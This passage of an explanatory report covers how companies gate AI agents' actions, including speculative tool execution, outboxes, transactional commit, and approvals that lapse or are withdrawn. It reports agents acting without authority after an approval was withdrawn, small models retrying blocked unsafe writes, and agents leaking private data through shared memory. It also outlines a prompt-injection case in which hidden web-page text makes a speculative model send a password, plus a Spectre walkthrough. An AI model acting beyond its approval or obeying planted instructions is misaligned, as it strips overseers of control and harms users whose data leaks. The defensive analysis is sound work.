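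*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a smaller gap for monitors judging a model's reasoning. They missed 42.2% of cases when they judged it step by step and 38.3% when they read the whole trace. The paper warns against treating the gap as a precise measure of how much checking early reduces detection, since the two conditions differed in more than one way.

Even a small difference between the early and late miss rates matters, because missed errors no longer cancel out in the comparison. If the checker in the worked example missed 14% of bad actions early and 10% late, the break-even residue would rise from 2.6% to about 7%. An irreversible action would still need the early check.

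More evidence doesn't always help. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), showing a judge model the agent's earlier steps made it more suspicious of both safe and unsafe runs. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that late checks can overlook silent failures, in which an action takes effect but changes the wrong thing. For example, a test may pass because it doesn't cover the damaged part. The paper proposes a fixed rule that refuses any action whose effect it can't verify in advance, on the grounds that an agent can retry after a wrongful refusal. The rule checks only whether the action will do what it was written to do, so it would allow a correctly formatted email with the wrong date.

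### Waiting for information

Waiting can also bring information, which the calculation so far has left out. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) describes this advantage of waiting in decisions such as whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent and its future benefits are uncertain, so an owner who will learn more later can keep both choices open by leaving the land alone.

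Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. The option value is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, minus the best average result of deciding now:

Option value = E[max(act, don't act)] − max(E[act], E[don't act])

Here E means the average over the possible news. The option value can't be negative, because someone who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. It doesn't depend on the decision-maker disliking risk.

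Suppose the agent has the training-day invitation ready and the hotel will confirm the date at noon. The agent's date has a 90% chance of being right. A correct invitation is worth $100, and a wrong one does $500 of harm. Sending it now is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500 = $40 on average. If the agent waits until noon, it will send the invitation only if the date is right, so waiting is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90 on average, before subtracting the cost of the delay. The option value is the $50 difference, so waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than $50.

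If the delay costs $5, the net gain from waiting is $45, and the company should use this net figure to decide whether to hold the email. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning while a choice stays open from the net value of keeping it open. Economists had often treated the two as the same.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions the argument needs: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn by waiting. Many agent actions don't meet the last condition. A shell command will look the same in an hour, so delaying it without checking it gains nothing. Waiting can also do permanent damage, as with the hotel's cancellation deadline. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming.

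Economists disagree about how far the result extends beyond yes-or-no choices. When the choice is how much to commit, some have found cases in which people who expect to learn more should commit more now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the genuine exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice. The dispute doesn't affect the decision whether to send an email, but it could affect how large a deposit the agent should pay the caterer.

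The option value may be small compared with errors in the basic estimates. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. The same is probably true for the company, because misjudging the harm from a leaked salary list could change its answer far more than anything it learns by noon.

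## Running ahead while effects are held back

While an agent waits until noon for a hotel to confirm a date, it can write the agenda and lay out the name badges on the assumption that the date is right, and keep everything in the project folder. If the hotel names another date, the agent deletes the drafts and starts again, and nobody outside the company sees the wrong ones. Engineers call this speculative execution, which means starting work before knowing whether it is needed or correct, and discarding it if it isn't.

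### Speculation in a processor

Programs are full of branches, points where the next instruction depends on some value, such as whether a number is within its limit. If that value isn't in the cache, a small and fast store for recently used data, fetching it from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, describe how a modern processor uses that time:

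1. It predicts which way the branch will go, based on a record of recent branches.
2. It saves a checkpoint of its registers, which hold the values it is working on.
3. It executes the instructions on the predicted path and queues the finished ones in a reorder buffer.
4. When the missing value arrives, it compares the prediction with the real outcome. If they agree, the instructions retire, which means that their results become final and visible. If they differ, the processor abandons those instructions, reloads the checkpoint and takes the other path.

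Instructions can finish in any order, but each retires only after all earlier ones have, so the program produces the same results as it would have without the guess. A wrong guess takes about as long as waiting would have.

### The output rule

When several computers work together, a guess made on one can spread to the others in messages. Some messages also reach input and output devices that cannot roll back to a checkpoint, which *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* calls the outside world. A system may send output to the outside world only once the work that produced it can no longer be rolled back.

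Strom and Yemini applied the rule to crashes in their 1985 paper *Optimistic Recovery in Distributed Systems*. A computer can recover from a crash by replaying a log of the messages it received, but saving each message before acting on it is slow. Under optimistic recovery, the computer acts first and saves the log later. If it crashes in between, it loses some work, and other computers may already have acted on messages produced by the lost work. Each computer therefore tracks which earlier messages its state depends on. According to their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message can leave the system once stable storage holds every message that led to it.

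*Virtual Time* (Jefferson, 1985) presents a version for simulations that run on many processors. Each process has its own simulated clock and handles whatever messages have arrived, without waiting to see whether one with an earlier timestamp will turn up. In Jefferson's example, a process has reached time 162 when a message stamped 135 arrives. The process restores the last state it saved before 135 and runs forward again, handling the late message in order. To withdraw the messages it sent between 135 and 162, it sends an antimessage after each one. When a message and its antimessage meet in a queue, both disappear. If the receiver has already acted on the original message, it rolls back too.

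An antimessage can't undo some actions that a message might request, such as dispensing cash or firing a missile (Jefferson's examples). The mechanism, called Time Warp, therefore calculates how far back any process could still go. This point, global virtual time, is the earliest time on any process's clock or on any message that has been sent but not yet processed. It never moves backwards, and the system can safely make final anything that happened before it. However, one slow process can delay the output of all the others.

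*Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System* (Nightingale, Chen and Flinn, 2005) applied the rule to ordinary programs with Speculator, a modification of the Linux operating system. When a program opens a file from a shared server, it normally has to check with the server that its local copy is up to date. It nearly always is, so Speculator saves a checkpoint, which takes 52 microseconds for a small program, and lets the program continue without waiting for the reply. In benchmarks over a network with a 30-millisecond delay, this made a widely used file system more than 14 times faster.

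Anything the program sends to the screen or the network waits in a buffer. Speculator releases the output when the guesses it depends on prove correct and discards it if one of them fails. Guesses the program makes later don't delay it. If the program tries something that can't be buffered, such as restarting the computer, it has to stop until its guesses are settled. If a second program reads a file that the first has provisionally changed, Speculator either makes the second program wait or checkpoints it too, so that both can roll back together.

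When Nightingale and colleagues built Speculator, they first blocked every request that a speculating program made to the operating system, which was slow but always correct. They then exempted one kind of request at a time, once they had established that it was harmless or that they could undo it. A company could introduce speculation for an agent's tools in the same way, exempting each tool only after working out what it can affect.

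### Coding agents that start tools early

AI agents spend much of their time waiting for tools. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 recorded runs of long software projects. The average run made 266 tool calls, which together took more than two and a half hours. The agent normally can't choose its next call until the previous one returns.

TomasuLLM takes its design from Tomasulo's algorithm, a 1967 method for executing a processor's instructions out of order. It adds two helper models to the main agent. One predicts the next tool call, and the other predicts its result so that the first can predict the call after it.

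Each guessed call runs in a copy-on-write overlay, which behaves like a full copy of the workspace but shares unchanged files with the original and stores only what the call changes. If the guess is wrong, the system discards the overlay. Creating an overlay for a call that only reads files takes about 0.08 seconds.

While the call runs, a tracing tool records every file the call reads and the version of each. The tool also records files the call looked for but didn't find, because an earlier step might still create one of them. In one run, the system started a syntax check early, and the agent then edited the file being checked. The recorded version no longer matched, so the system discarded the result and ran the check again.

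Other guesses have to wait because they depend on something that doesn't exist yet. If the agent is about to restart a server and then test it, a test that starts early will run against the old server. TomasuLLM prepares the overlay for such a test but doesn't run it until the restart has committed. Yu and colleagues also tried running these tests early. The system accepted no wrong results, but it had to reject 10.6 stale results per task instead of 1.1, and it lost about a quarter of the time saving.

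A guessed result commits only in the agent's own order, after every earlier step has committed and the main agent has asked for the same call. The system then makes four checks:

- The call is exactly the one that the main agent requested.
- Everything it read is still current, and every file it failed to find is still missing.
- Its recorded output is valid under the tool's rules, which ignore details such as running time.
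- Its recorded changes can still be applied to the workspace.

If any check fails, the system discards the result and runs the call normally. But if only the predicted output was wrong, the system can still commit the real output, and it discards just the later guesses that relied on the prediction.

TomasuLLM never runs some calls early, including network messages that can't safely be repeated, server restarts and the final submission of the work. It doesn't run guessed edits either, because the text of an edit depends on what the agent has read, so a guess would be made up.

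Yu and colleagues measured the speed-up on three sets of software tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Speed-up | Share of time in tools without speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported problems in code) | 100 | 1.31 times | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 28 | 1.35 times | 40% |
| SWE-Marathon (very long software projects) | 18 | 1.27 times | 24% |

Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks reached a six-hour limit before finishing. For these tasks, the researchers compared how long each version took to complete the same number of calls.

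The gain depends mostly on how much of its time the agent spends on tools, so an agent that mostly writes text would gain very little. If tools take a fraction f of the total time, hiding all of that time would make the agent 1/(1 − f) times as fast. On average, SWE-Marathon tasks that spent less than 15% of their time in tools ran 1.07 times as fast, and those that spent more than 40% ran 1.60 times as fast.

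Yu and colleagues checked one in ten calls from the SWE-Marathon runs, or 4,010 records, for errors. They found no false accepts, which are results the system committed even though a normal run would have produced something different. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file changed after the guess had read it, and the system stopped all 20. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 41.7% of the tasks with or without speculation.

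Zero errors in 4,010 records is strong evidence, but the true error rate could still be as high as 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, agents making 266 calls per run could commit one wrong result every five runs. The audit also covers only what the tracing tool can follow, which is files and local processes. Calls that depend on remote services or a full web browser don't run early, so the audit doesn't show how well the method would handle them.

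### Guessing what a tool will return

TomasuLLM uses a predicted output only to guess further calls. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the main model itself continues from the prediction. Suppose the agent runs a command that compares two files. AOSpec might predict that the files are identical, and the main model would start its next step while the command was still running. When the real output arrives, AOSpec keeps that work only if the prediction matches the output character for character.

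Most correct predictions save little time because most tool calls are short. In the runs Chen and colleagues studied, the 17% of calls that lasted a second or more accounted for 97% of all tool time. AOSpec therefore ranks possible outputs by their probability multiplied by the time the call would probably take. On two of the configurations, this ranking saved an average of 60.5 seconds of waiting per run, compared with 47.6 seconds for ranking by probability alone.

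Some outputs can't be predicted, such as the accuracy of a model that the agent is training. For these, AOSpec guesses the action and runs it early in a fork, a separate copy of the environment. A slow action should ideally start several steps ahead, but earlier systems could use its result only if they had also guessed every step in between correctly. The chance of getting the whole chain right fell from 20.9% for one step to 2.4% for three and 1.2% for five.

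AOSpec guesses only the slow action. It accepts the result if the agent later requests exactly that action and the files are at the same version as when the fork began. The agent can take any steps in between that don't change the files. This is simpler than tracking individual files, as TomasuLLM does, but it wastes more work because a change to any file makes the fork useless, even if the guessed action never read that file.

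Chen and colleagues exclude inputs and effects outside the file system. Deleting a fork removes the files that the action wrote, but it can't take back a message or cancel a hotel booking. The version number also covers only files, so it can't show when outside inputs have changed. If a guessed call checked which hotel rooms were free and somebody then booked the last one, the version numbers would still match and the outdated answer would be accepted.

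On Terminal-Bench, AOSpec reduced total time by 11.8% when the main model took 20 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or part of one) and by 32.5% when it took 1 millisecond. Faster models spend a larger share of their time waiting for tools, so speculation is likely to become more useful as models speed up. These figures come from replaying recorded runs so that every method faced the same actions, and Chen and colleagues calculated how long the model took from the number of tokens. TomasuLLM's main results come from live runs, so they are better evidence of what a user would notice.

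### What wrong guesses cost

Jefferson argued that discarded work shouldn't count as wasted time, because the process would otherwise have been idle. That is reasonable for a processor with no other work, but every guess an AI agent makes costs money, and the computers that make the guesses could be serving another user.

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, measured how often a faster model guesses correctly. In chess games between two AI players, one of three guesses matched the opponent's move in 54.7% of rounds, which saved 19.5% of the playing time. In a simulated shop, the system guessed a customer's request while the customer was typing, and got 22% to 38% of the necessary tool calls right. For questions that required several Wikipedia searches, one of three guesses matched the real search up to 46% of the time. A search with the same meaning but different wording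 counted as a miss.

They also derived formulas for the time saved and the extra cost, each as a share of what a long run would normally need:

- Time saved = s × h / (1 + h)
- Extra cost = n − (n + s) × h / (1 + h)

Here n is the number of different guesses per step, h is the chance that at least one is right, and s is close to 1 when the guesses arrive almost at once. Even perfect guesses can't cut the total time by more than half, because after a correct guess the next step starts early and leaves no waiting period to guess again during. With three different, instant guesses per step and the hit rate from chess, the formulas give a time saving of at most 35% and an extra cost of 159%, which makes the total about 2.6 times the original cost.

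In chess, Ye and colleagues pursued only the guesses that another predictor gave a better than even chance of being right. This saved more time than pursuing one or two guesses at every step, and it cost less.

TomasuLLM also uses a lot of computing power. It discards 58% of the guesses it launches. Its two guessing models use 1,480 seconds of GPU time per task, nearly as much as the main agent's 1,640 seconds. Yu and colleagues point out that the same hardware could run roughly one more agent without speculation. The extra computation makes sense when a person is waiting for one result, but much less sense for a company that runs hundreds of agents overnight.

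A good hit rate doesn't guarantee that guessing saves much time. Chen and colleagues tried the method from *Speculative Actions* on Terminal-Bench and found almost no benefit in most settings. The system could start a guessed call only a few seconds early, while the main model was writing its request, but the call itself might take minutes.

In one experiment, Ye and colleagues let guesses take effect immediately. A fast model adjusted a setting that controls how Linux shares out processor time, and a slower model overrode it every 10 to 15 seconds. The two models together found the best setting in about 13 seconds, while the slow model alone needed about 200. A bad guess caused about a second of poor performance before the next adjustment replaced it, but most of an office agent's actions are harder to replace.

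### Matching the agent is different from being safe

Ye and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both call their systems "lossless", meaning that speculation leaves the outcome as it would have been if the agent had taken each step in turn. This guarantee is useful, but correctness here means matching the agent's own choices.

Suppose the agent is about to attach the salary list to the training-day invitation, and a smaller model correctly predicts this email. Every check for a match succeeds because the action is the one the agent chose, the files are current and the draft is accurate. A lossless system will reproduce the mistake, and perhaps do so a few seconds sooner. None of TomasuLLM's four checks tests whether the action is acceptable, and its zero false accepts don't measure that, so a company that uses speculation still needs a gate for harmful actions.

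When Ye and colleagues discuss safety, they mostly mean that the system must be able to reverse a wrong guess. They allow it to do this through snapshots, sandboxes, or compensation such as refunds. Compensation seems a poor fit for guesses, because with the hit rates from their simulated shop, an agent that placed orders based on guesses would have to refund most of them.

Speculation also creates actions that the main agent never chose. TomasuLLM guesses actions with a model much smaller than the main one, and the smaller model's first choice matches the main agent's next action only 46% of the time. A gate that checks only the main agent's requests would miss the wrong guesses. Missing a guessed command that deletes files in an overlay matters little, because the originals survive. But if a guessed call can reach anything outside the overlay, the gate has to check it before it starts.

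Holding results back gives a safety check more time. While the agent works on later steps, a gate can examine the actual changes in the overlay, which reveal more than the command that made them. Ye and colleagues cite 2008 research that used speculation to run security checks in parallel. If the agent has enough other work to do in the overlay, it avoids most of the $0.20 cost of waiting in the worked example. The same approach can extend to a whole task, with one check before any of its effects leave the system.

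### Traces of discarded work

Kocher and colleagues showed in 2018 that mistakes in work a processor discards can compromise security, even though the processor undoes them. Processor designers had long assumed that undoing the mistakes made them safe. The attack, called Spectre, worked on processors from Intel and AMD and on ARM-based phone chips.

The attacker gives a program many valid inputs, so that the processor comes to predict that the next one will be valid too, and then supplies an invalid one. Before the program's check has finished, the processor runs ahead, reads a secret that the check should have protected, and loads a part of memory whose location depends on the secret. When the check fails, the processor discards this work, but the loaded memory stays in the cache. Cached data is faster to read, so the attacker can time a few reads to find out which part of memory was loaded,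 and work out the secret from that. The researchers used this attack to read the entire memory of a test program, and wrote JavaScript that read data from the browser running it.

*SoK* (2021), an overview of defences against Spectre, explains that the rollback erases the effects a program can see, while changes to the cache can persist. The rollback worked as its designers intended, but they had left the cache out of the state it needed to restore.

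Speculator's designers deliberately let programs see some provisional bookkeeping about the disk, so a new file might receive a different internal number after a wrong guess. Hardly anyone would care which number it received, as long as no other file had the same one. Whether a trace of a wrong guess matters depends on who can see it and what they could learn from it.

An agent leaves a similar trace when a discarded branch has contacted an outside server. Ye and colleagues count web searches among the calls that normally have no externally visible side effects. This is true from the user's side, since an unused search result changes nothing in the agent's work, but the search company has still received the query. Suppose the attendance list notes that one employee is recovering from surgery, and a guessing model searches for hotels with suitable rooms, using the employee's name and condition.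 The main agent then decides to ask the caterer about lunch instead, so the system discards the search. A log of committed calls only won't show the search, but the search company may keep the query for years.

An attacker could exploit this in much the same way as Spectre. A web page might contain hidden instructions to put a password into a web address and open it. The main model might ignore these instructions while a smaller, faster model follows them and makes the request as a guess. The system would discard the branch because of the mismatch, but only after the password had been sent. This is an inference from how the systems work. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy, time and cost, but not what outside servers could learn from wrong guesses.

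TomasuLLM and AOSpec avoid most of this risk by excluding network effects, and TomasuLLM blocked both of the unrepeatable network messages in its tests. The exclusion makes them somewhat slower, because a search can't be buffered like screen output when the agent needs the reply to continue. A company could let guessed calls search a saved copy of public pages, or apply Waghmare and Sufi's rule that once the agent has read any data, a guess can contact only approved destinations. Any other search would have to wait until the main agent asked for it and the gate had checked it.

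## Releasing an agent's effects as one checked unit

A gate that checks each call separately can approve every step of a task and still let a bad result through. *Cordon* gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads the application's logs, which contain an API key, a kind of password that lets one program use another. It runs commands to summarise the errors, writes a note about the repair, and prepares a message to the engineers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step looks reasonable, because the agent needs the logs, the commands are routine and the engineers expect a message. But the agent wrote the message from its summary of the logs, so the key may end up in the chat.

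A filter on outgoing messages can search for the key, but it will probably miss one that the agent has encoded. No filter can identify every leak from the message alone. Suppose one agent writes "The payment server is down until 6 p.m." from a public status page, and another writes the same sentence from a confidential log. Only the second is a leak, and a check needs the history of the task to tell them apart.

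The alternative is to hold back the task's changes and check them as one unit before they take effect. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines such a unit as a series of model and tool steps that commits only if the task's required conditions hold. Otherwise, the system rolls back the steps or compensates for them.

### Checking a whole task at once

Cordon runs between the agent and its tools. It puts changes to local files into shadow state, a private version of the workspace. The agent then reads from this version, so it can build on its own edits, but nobody else can see them. Messages and other external effects go into an outbox, where each entry lists the destination, the content, the earlier results it is based on and the authority for sending it.

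Cordon also records lineage, meaning which earlier results each new result came from. It gives each tool result an identifier and adds a link whenever a later step summarises it, passes it to a command or puts it in a message. In the outage example, the links run from the log to the summary to the Slack message.

Before the task commits, Cordon evaluates the file changes, the outbox, the lineage and the agent's permissions together. One rule forbids any chain of links from a secret to an unauthorised destination, which catches the Slack message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word. Another is that a person's approval covers only one action, one destination and a limited time. If the task passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages; otherwise it discards both.

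The researchers built 45 risky workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as a secret leaking in altered form or a command deleting too many files. With no defence, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14 before commit, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote logins. This was visible in the change to shadow state but not in the request.

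The comparison probably overstates Cordon's advantage. Each existing defence was tested only on its own five workflows, so the score of 14 out of 45 doesn't show how well a company would do by running several of them together. The rules that Cordon enforces also defined what counted as a violation. And since every workflow was risky, a gate that refused everything would have scored 45 too. Results on ordinary tasks are better evidence that Cordon doesn't just refuse everything. On simulated customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on command-line tasks it always succeeded either way.

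Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds in 15 trials of scripted failures, and the task could resume every time. Restoring the files with Git took about 11 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, because Git ignores untracked files. But Cordon does much of its work before anything fails by copying the workspace before it runs a command, so commands start more slowly in a large project. Running the failed step, rolling back and testing that work could continue took 179 milliseconds in total, compared with about 100 for Git.

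An outbox can be much simpler than Cordon's. GitHub has a product for running agents that can read a project but can't write to it. The agent submits a list of the changes it wants, such as a comment or a proposed code edit. When it finishes, fixed filters process the list, for instance by limiting the number of proposed edits and removing passwords. Separate jobs with write permission then carry out the remaining changes, as GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) calls this principle "stage and vet all writes".

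### Deciding when effects become final

Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, is designed for tasks where tools fail and several agents change the same things at once. In their example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a rental car, then emails the traveller a confirmation. If each step became final as soon as its tool returned, a failed flight booking could leave the traveller with a hotel room but no flight. Atomix therefore separates running a tool from making its effect final, and the rule for making it final depends on whether the effect can be undone.

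| Effect | While the task runs | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | The tool runs at once | Atomix accepts the result as final | Atomix compensates |
| Easy to delay, such as a local file change | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds the call | Atomix makes the call | Atomix discards it |

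Atomix runs the bookings immediately and passes the providers' real confirmations to the agent. It holds the email and gives the agent a placeholder reply saying the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the bookings already made, latest first, and discards the email. The hotel's cancellation fee still applies.

Before the task can commit, the orchestrator (the software that runs the agent) has to seal it, declaring that the task won't read or change anything more. Without sealing, Atomix might release the email just before the agent added another booking that failed. If an effect arrives after sealing, Atomix aborts the task.

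Atomix also has to know that no earlier work can still interfere. It numbers the tasks in order and keeps a frontier for each resource, such as a hotel reservation. The orchestrator moves a resource's frontier up to a number only when every task with a lower number that touches the resource has finished. A task T with number e(T) may commit only if:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change

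Suppose the trip is task 7, and another agent's change to the same hotel reservation, task 5, is unfinished. The hotel's frontier can't reach 7 until task 5 commits or aborts, so Atomix holds the traveller's email until then. If task 5 changes the reservation, the trip depends on old information, so Atomix aborts the trip and retries it. The frontier resembles the global virtual time in Jefferson's simulations, but each resource has its own frontier, so a slow change to one hotel doesn't delay bookings at another.

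Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 simulated customer-service tasks. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a tool that acted but whose reply never arrived. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicate or unfinished effects. With six of the seven alternatives, it completed between 0% and 7%. With the seventh, checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs it again, it completed 53%, a statistical tie with Atomix. The two methods also tied in a larger run of 114 trials at a lower fault rate. Even with no faults, the agent completed only six of ten tasks with Atomix and most of the alternatives, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the agent, which used an older model.

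Atomix and checkpoint replay differ in how they handle irreversible effects. In 500 trials, the agent tried to send an email as part of a task that had to be abandoned. Atomix released none of these emails, while a system that relied on compensation released 400. Checkpoint replay released 200, because running a step again can send its email again. In another 500 trials where the email was valid, every method delivered it every time.

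Two other methods also released no invalid emails, but they required roughly 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Holding back the email seems to be the important step, and Atomix makes it easier to do for many tools.

Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense. If the agent books a hotel, flight and car for the wrong week and every tool works, Atomix commits the trip. It committed a task with invalid content in all 22 attempts. When the researchers added a rule that recognised the error, it committed none, so somebody still has to write the rule or review the task. Cordon includes rules about secrets and permissions, but those wouldn't catch the wrong week either.

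The two systems also differ in how much work they check as one unit. Cordon's unit is everything the agent does for one assignment, while Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the smallest group of steps whose effects must settle together. A larger unit gives the check more evidence, but it also delays the effects and leaves more time for the facts they depend on to change.

### Approvals that go out of date

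Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, describe an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. During the wait, somebody might correct the spelling of the customer's name, lower the limit to £90, lower it to £50, or issue the refund. All four change the records, so a system that checks only for changes would stop the refund in every case. But the refund is still justified after the spelling correction or the reduction to £90.

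Their system, ATR, stores the conditions that justify an action and rechecks only those that a change might affect. It then keeps the action, updates a detail such as the name, has the agent replan, or blocks the action. In 210,000 runs of 15 test cases, ATR always chose the intended outcome. A rule that made the agent replan after any change would have caused needless replanning in 84,000 of those runs. However, ATR's choices and the intended outcomes were based on the same written conditions, so the test doesn't show whether people would write the right conditions.

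Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what happens when the conditions are incomplete. They used sixteen kinds of database operation, such as deleting an unused file or granting someone access, and changed the data just before the agent's write. Three guards ran their checks in the same step as the write.

| What makes the guard block the write | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unforeseen hazards stopped |
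|---|---|---|
| Any change to the system's state | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| A new version of the record the agent read | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| A written safety condition that no longer holds | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The guards allowed no unsafe writes when the written conditions covered the hazard. Without a guard, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. A separate check just before the write did no better than having no guard when the researchers timed a change to fall between the check and the write, but with more natural timing it allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts.

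The five unforeseen hazards included an approval that had expired and a file that another job had just started to use. The guard that checked only written conditions missed all five. The cruder guards caught three, only because those hazards also happened to change the record's version, and missed the two that involved other tables.

Checking the written conditions is therefore better for frequent, well-understood actions, since false rejections would soon add up. For a rare irreversible action, a company could also have a person look again whenever the record has changed at all. The extra reviews would take little work, and reviewers would sometimes catch a condition nobody had thought to write down.

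Adding the missing condition doesn't always fix the problem. Zheng and colleagues added a rule against deleting a file that another job was using. The rule worked if the other job had already registered its use, but if the registration and the deletion overlapped, the database still deleted the file in all 100 trials. The problem disappeared only when both operations had to take the same lock first.

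The guard also shouldn't rely on the agent to report which version it read. Some small models often copied the number wrongly. If the agent read version 17 but reported 18, and a harmful change then moved the record to version 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. Unsafe writes went through this way in 4.9% of decisions across three models, and none did when the surrounding software kept track of the number.

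A blocked agent may try again. The small models in the test retried an unsafe action 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and could read only an outdated copy. They retried 26.6% of the time when they also received the current data, and 1.6% of the time when the notice named the failed condition and the value behind it. A useful refusal for the refund would therefore include the new limit of £50.

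### Approvals that somebody withdraws

An agent can lose permission to make a change even when the data stays the same. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) told agents to make a change only while their approval and its conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition during the task. When the agents weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A notice reduced these counts to one and zero. But somebody can withdraw an approval after the agent last checks it, so the service that makes the change needs to check too.

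Santos-Grueiro tested this by adding an approval check to Atomix. Without the check, Atomix published in all ten trials, including six in which the approval had expired or been withdrawn. With it, Atomix published in only the four trials with valid approval. It stopped two of the other six at the last moment, because the approval had disappeared after an earlier check passed. The trials were built to expose this gap, so they don't show how often it occurs.

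This is harder when the approval and the data are in different systems, because the system holding the data can't verify that the approval is still valid at the moment of the write. In Zheng and colleagues' test, withdrawing permission after approval but before the write led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of attempts. One solution is a reservation, in which the approval system issues a single-use permit that covers exactly one action and soon expires. The system holding the data uses up the permit in the same step as the write.

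A reservation stays valid until it expires, even if somebody withdraws the approval first, so its lifetime should be short. But if it is too short, good actions will fail. When Santos-Grueiro ran the systems on two cloud machines, with sixteen workers writing to different records, about 97% of writes finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime and practically all within 300 milliseconds. A person withdrawing an approval would hardly notice either delay.

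An approval can also fail to match the action from the start. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about three agent products. In five, an approval still applied after a change, for instance when somebody rewrote a script the user had already approved. In the other twelve, the product ran something the user hadn't approved, such as a command with hidden arguments, even though nothing had changed since the approval. The approval should therefore identify the exact content of the action, and a commit guard should compare that content with what is about to run.

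### Acting on unconfirmed beliefs

An agent can also act on information that nobody has confirmed. Many agents keep notes in a shared memory, where other agents treat a note as true as soon as it is written. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates writing a note from accepting it as a belief. A new note is tentative, and it commits only if its source is confident or trusted, it is within its period of validity, it survives comparison with conflicting notes, and it doesn't depend on a note that is being withdrawn.

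MemTX blocks irreversible calls while new notes, including those by other agents, are still tentative, but it lets reversible calls go ahead. In the paper's example, a support agent looks up order 841 and notes that the customer is eligible for a refund. It can't issue the refund until the memory accepts the note or the agent drops it. For the training day, an agent that had noted a date from the hotel's email could edit the schedule at once but would have to commit the note before inviting anyone.

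In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that caused no harmful refunds with any of five models. With GPT-5.5, MemTX completed every case, while a version of Cordon that could also withdraw notes completed half and caused harm in a quarter. Li and colleagues built that version themselves and designed the cases around shared-memory failures, which Cordon wasn't made to handle.

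The rule is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't check whether the facts behind a particular refund have passed. Even the strictest setting requires only at least one fully accepted belief in memory, which can be unrelated to the refund. A company could strengthen the rule by requiring each irreversible call to list the beliefs it depends on, as ATR does with conditions.

But an agent may leave something off the list. In one group of tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods failed every case. GPT-5.5 hadn't recorded the source of the information, so there was no link to check. Cordon creates its links from tool calls rather than the agent's account, which should help, but a model can still use a fact from one call in another without quoting it.

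### Where holding effects back fails

All of these systems protect only the calls that pass through them. If the agent can open a shell and run a mail program, its email won't wait in an outbox. Cordon rejects tools it can't monitor, or at least records their use, and it blocks network access for commands by default. GitHub's arrangement seems safer because the agent has no write permission. A company could do the same with email by giving the outbox, rather than the agent, the password.

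Atomix can release invalid effects if a tool is mislabelled, even when the call passes through it. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool, Atomix released 300 of the 500 invalid emails. When the description of which resources a tool touches was too narrow, conflicting changes went through in 66 of 200 trials. When it was too broad, tasks waited for each other unnecessarily, but nothing unsafe happened. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to list too many resources than too few.

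Checking effects as one unit also doesn't guarantee that they all take place. Suppose the training-day task ends with a payment to the caterer and an email telling the attendees that lunch is included. Atomix has to release these one after the other, and if the payment goes through but the mail server is down, it can't take the payment back. It retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effect went out. Only the outside services could prevent this, by letting a customer reserve an action and confirm it later, and most don't. The company can still choose the order, and here it should pay first. If the email then fails, the company can send it the next day, but if it sent the email first and the payment failed, it would have to send a correction.

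Finally, some tasks can't continue on a placeholder. If the agent asks a caterer for thirty gluten-free lunches, being told that the question is queued doesn't help the agent choose a menu. The agent might also mistake the placeholder for a real result and tell its user that the caterer has the question. The company has to split such a task, checking and releasing the question first, then starting a new unit when the answer arrives. But the question then goes out before anyone can review the rest of the plan, so the check has to cover everything the question reveals about the attendees.

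## Undoing actions that have already taken effect

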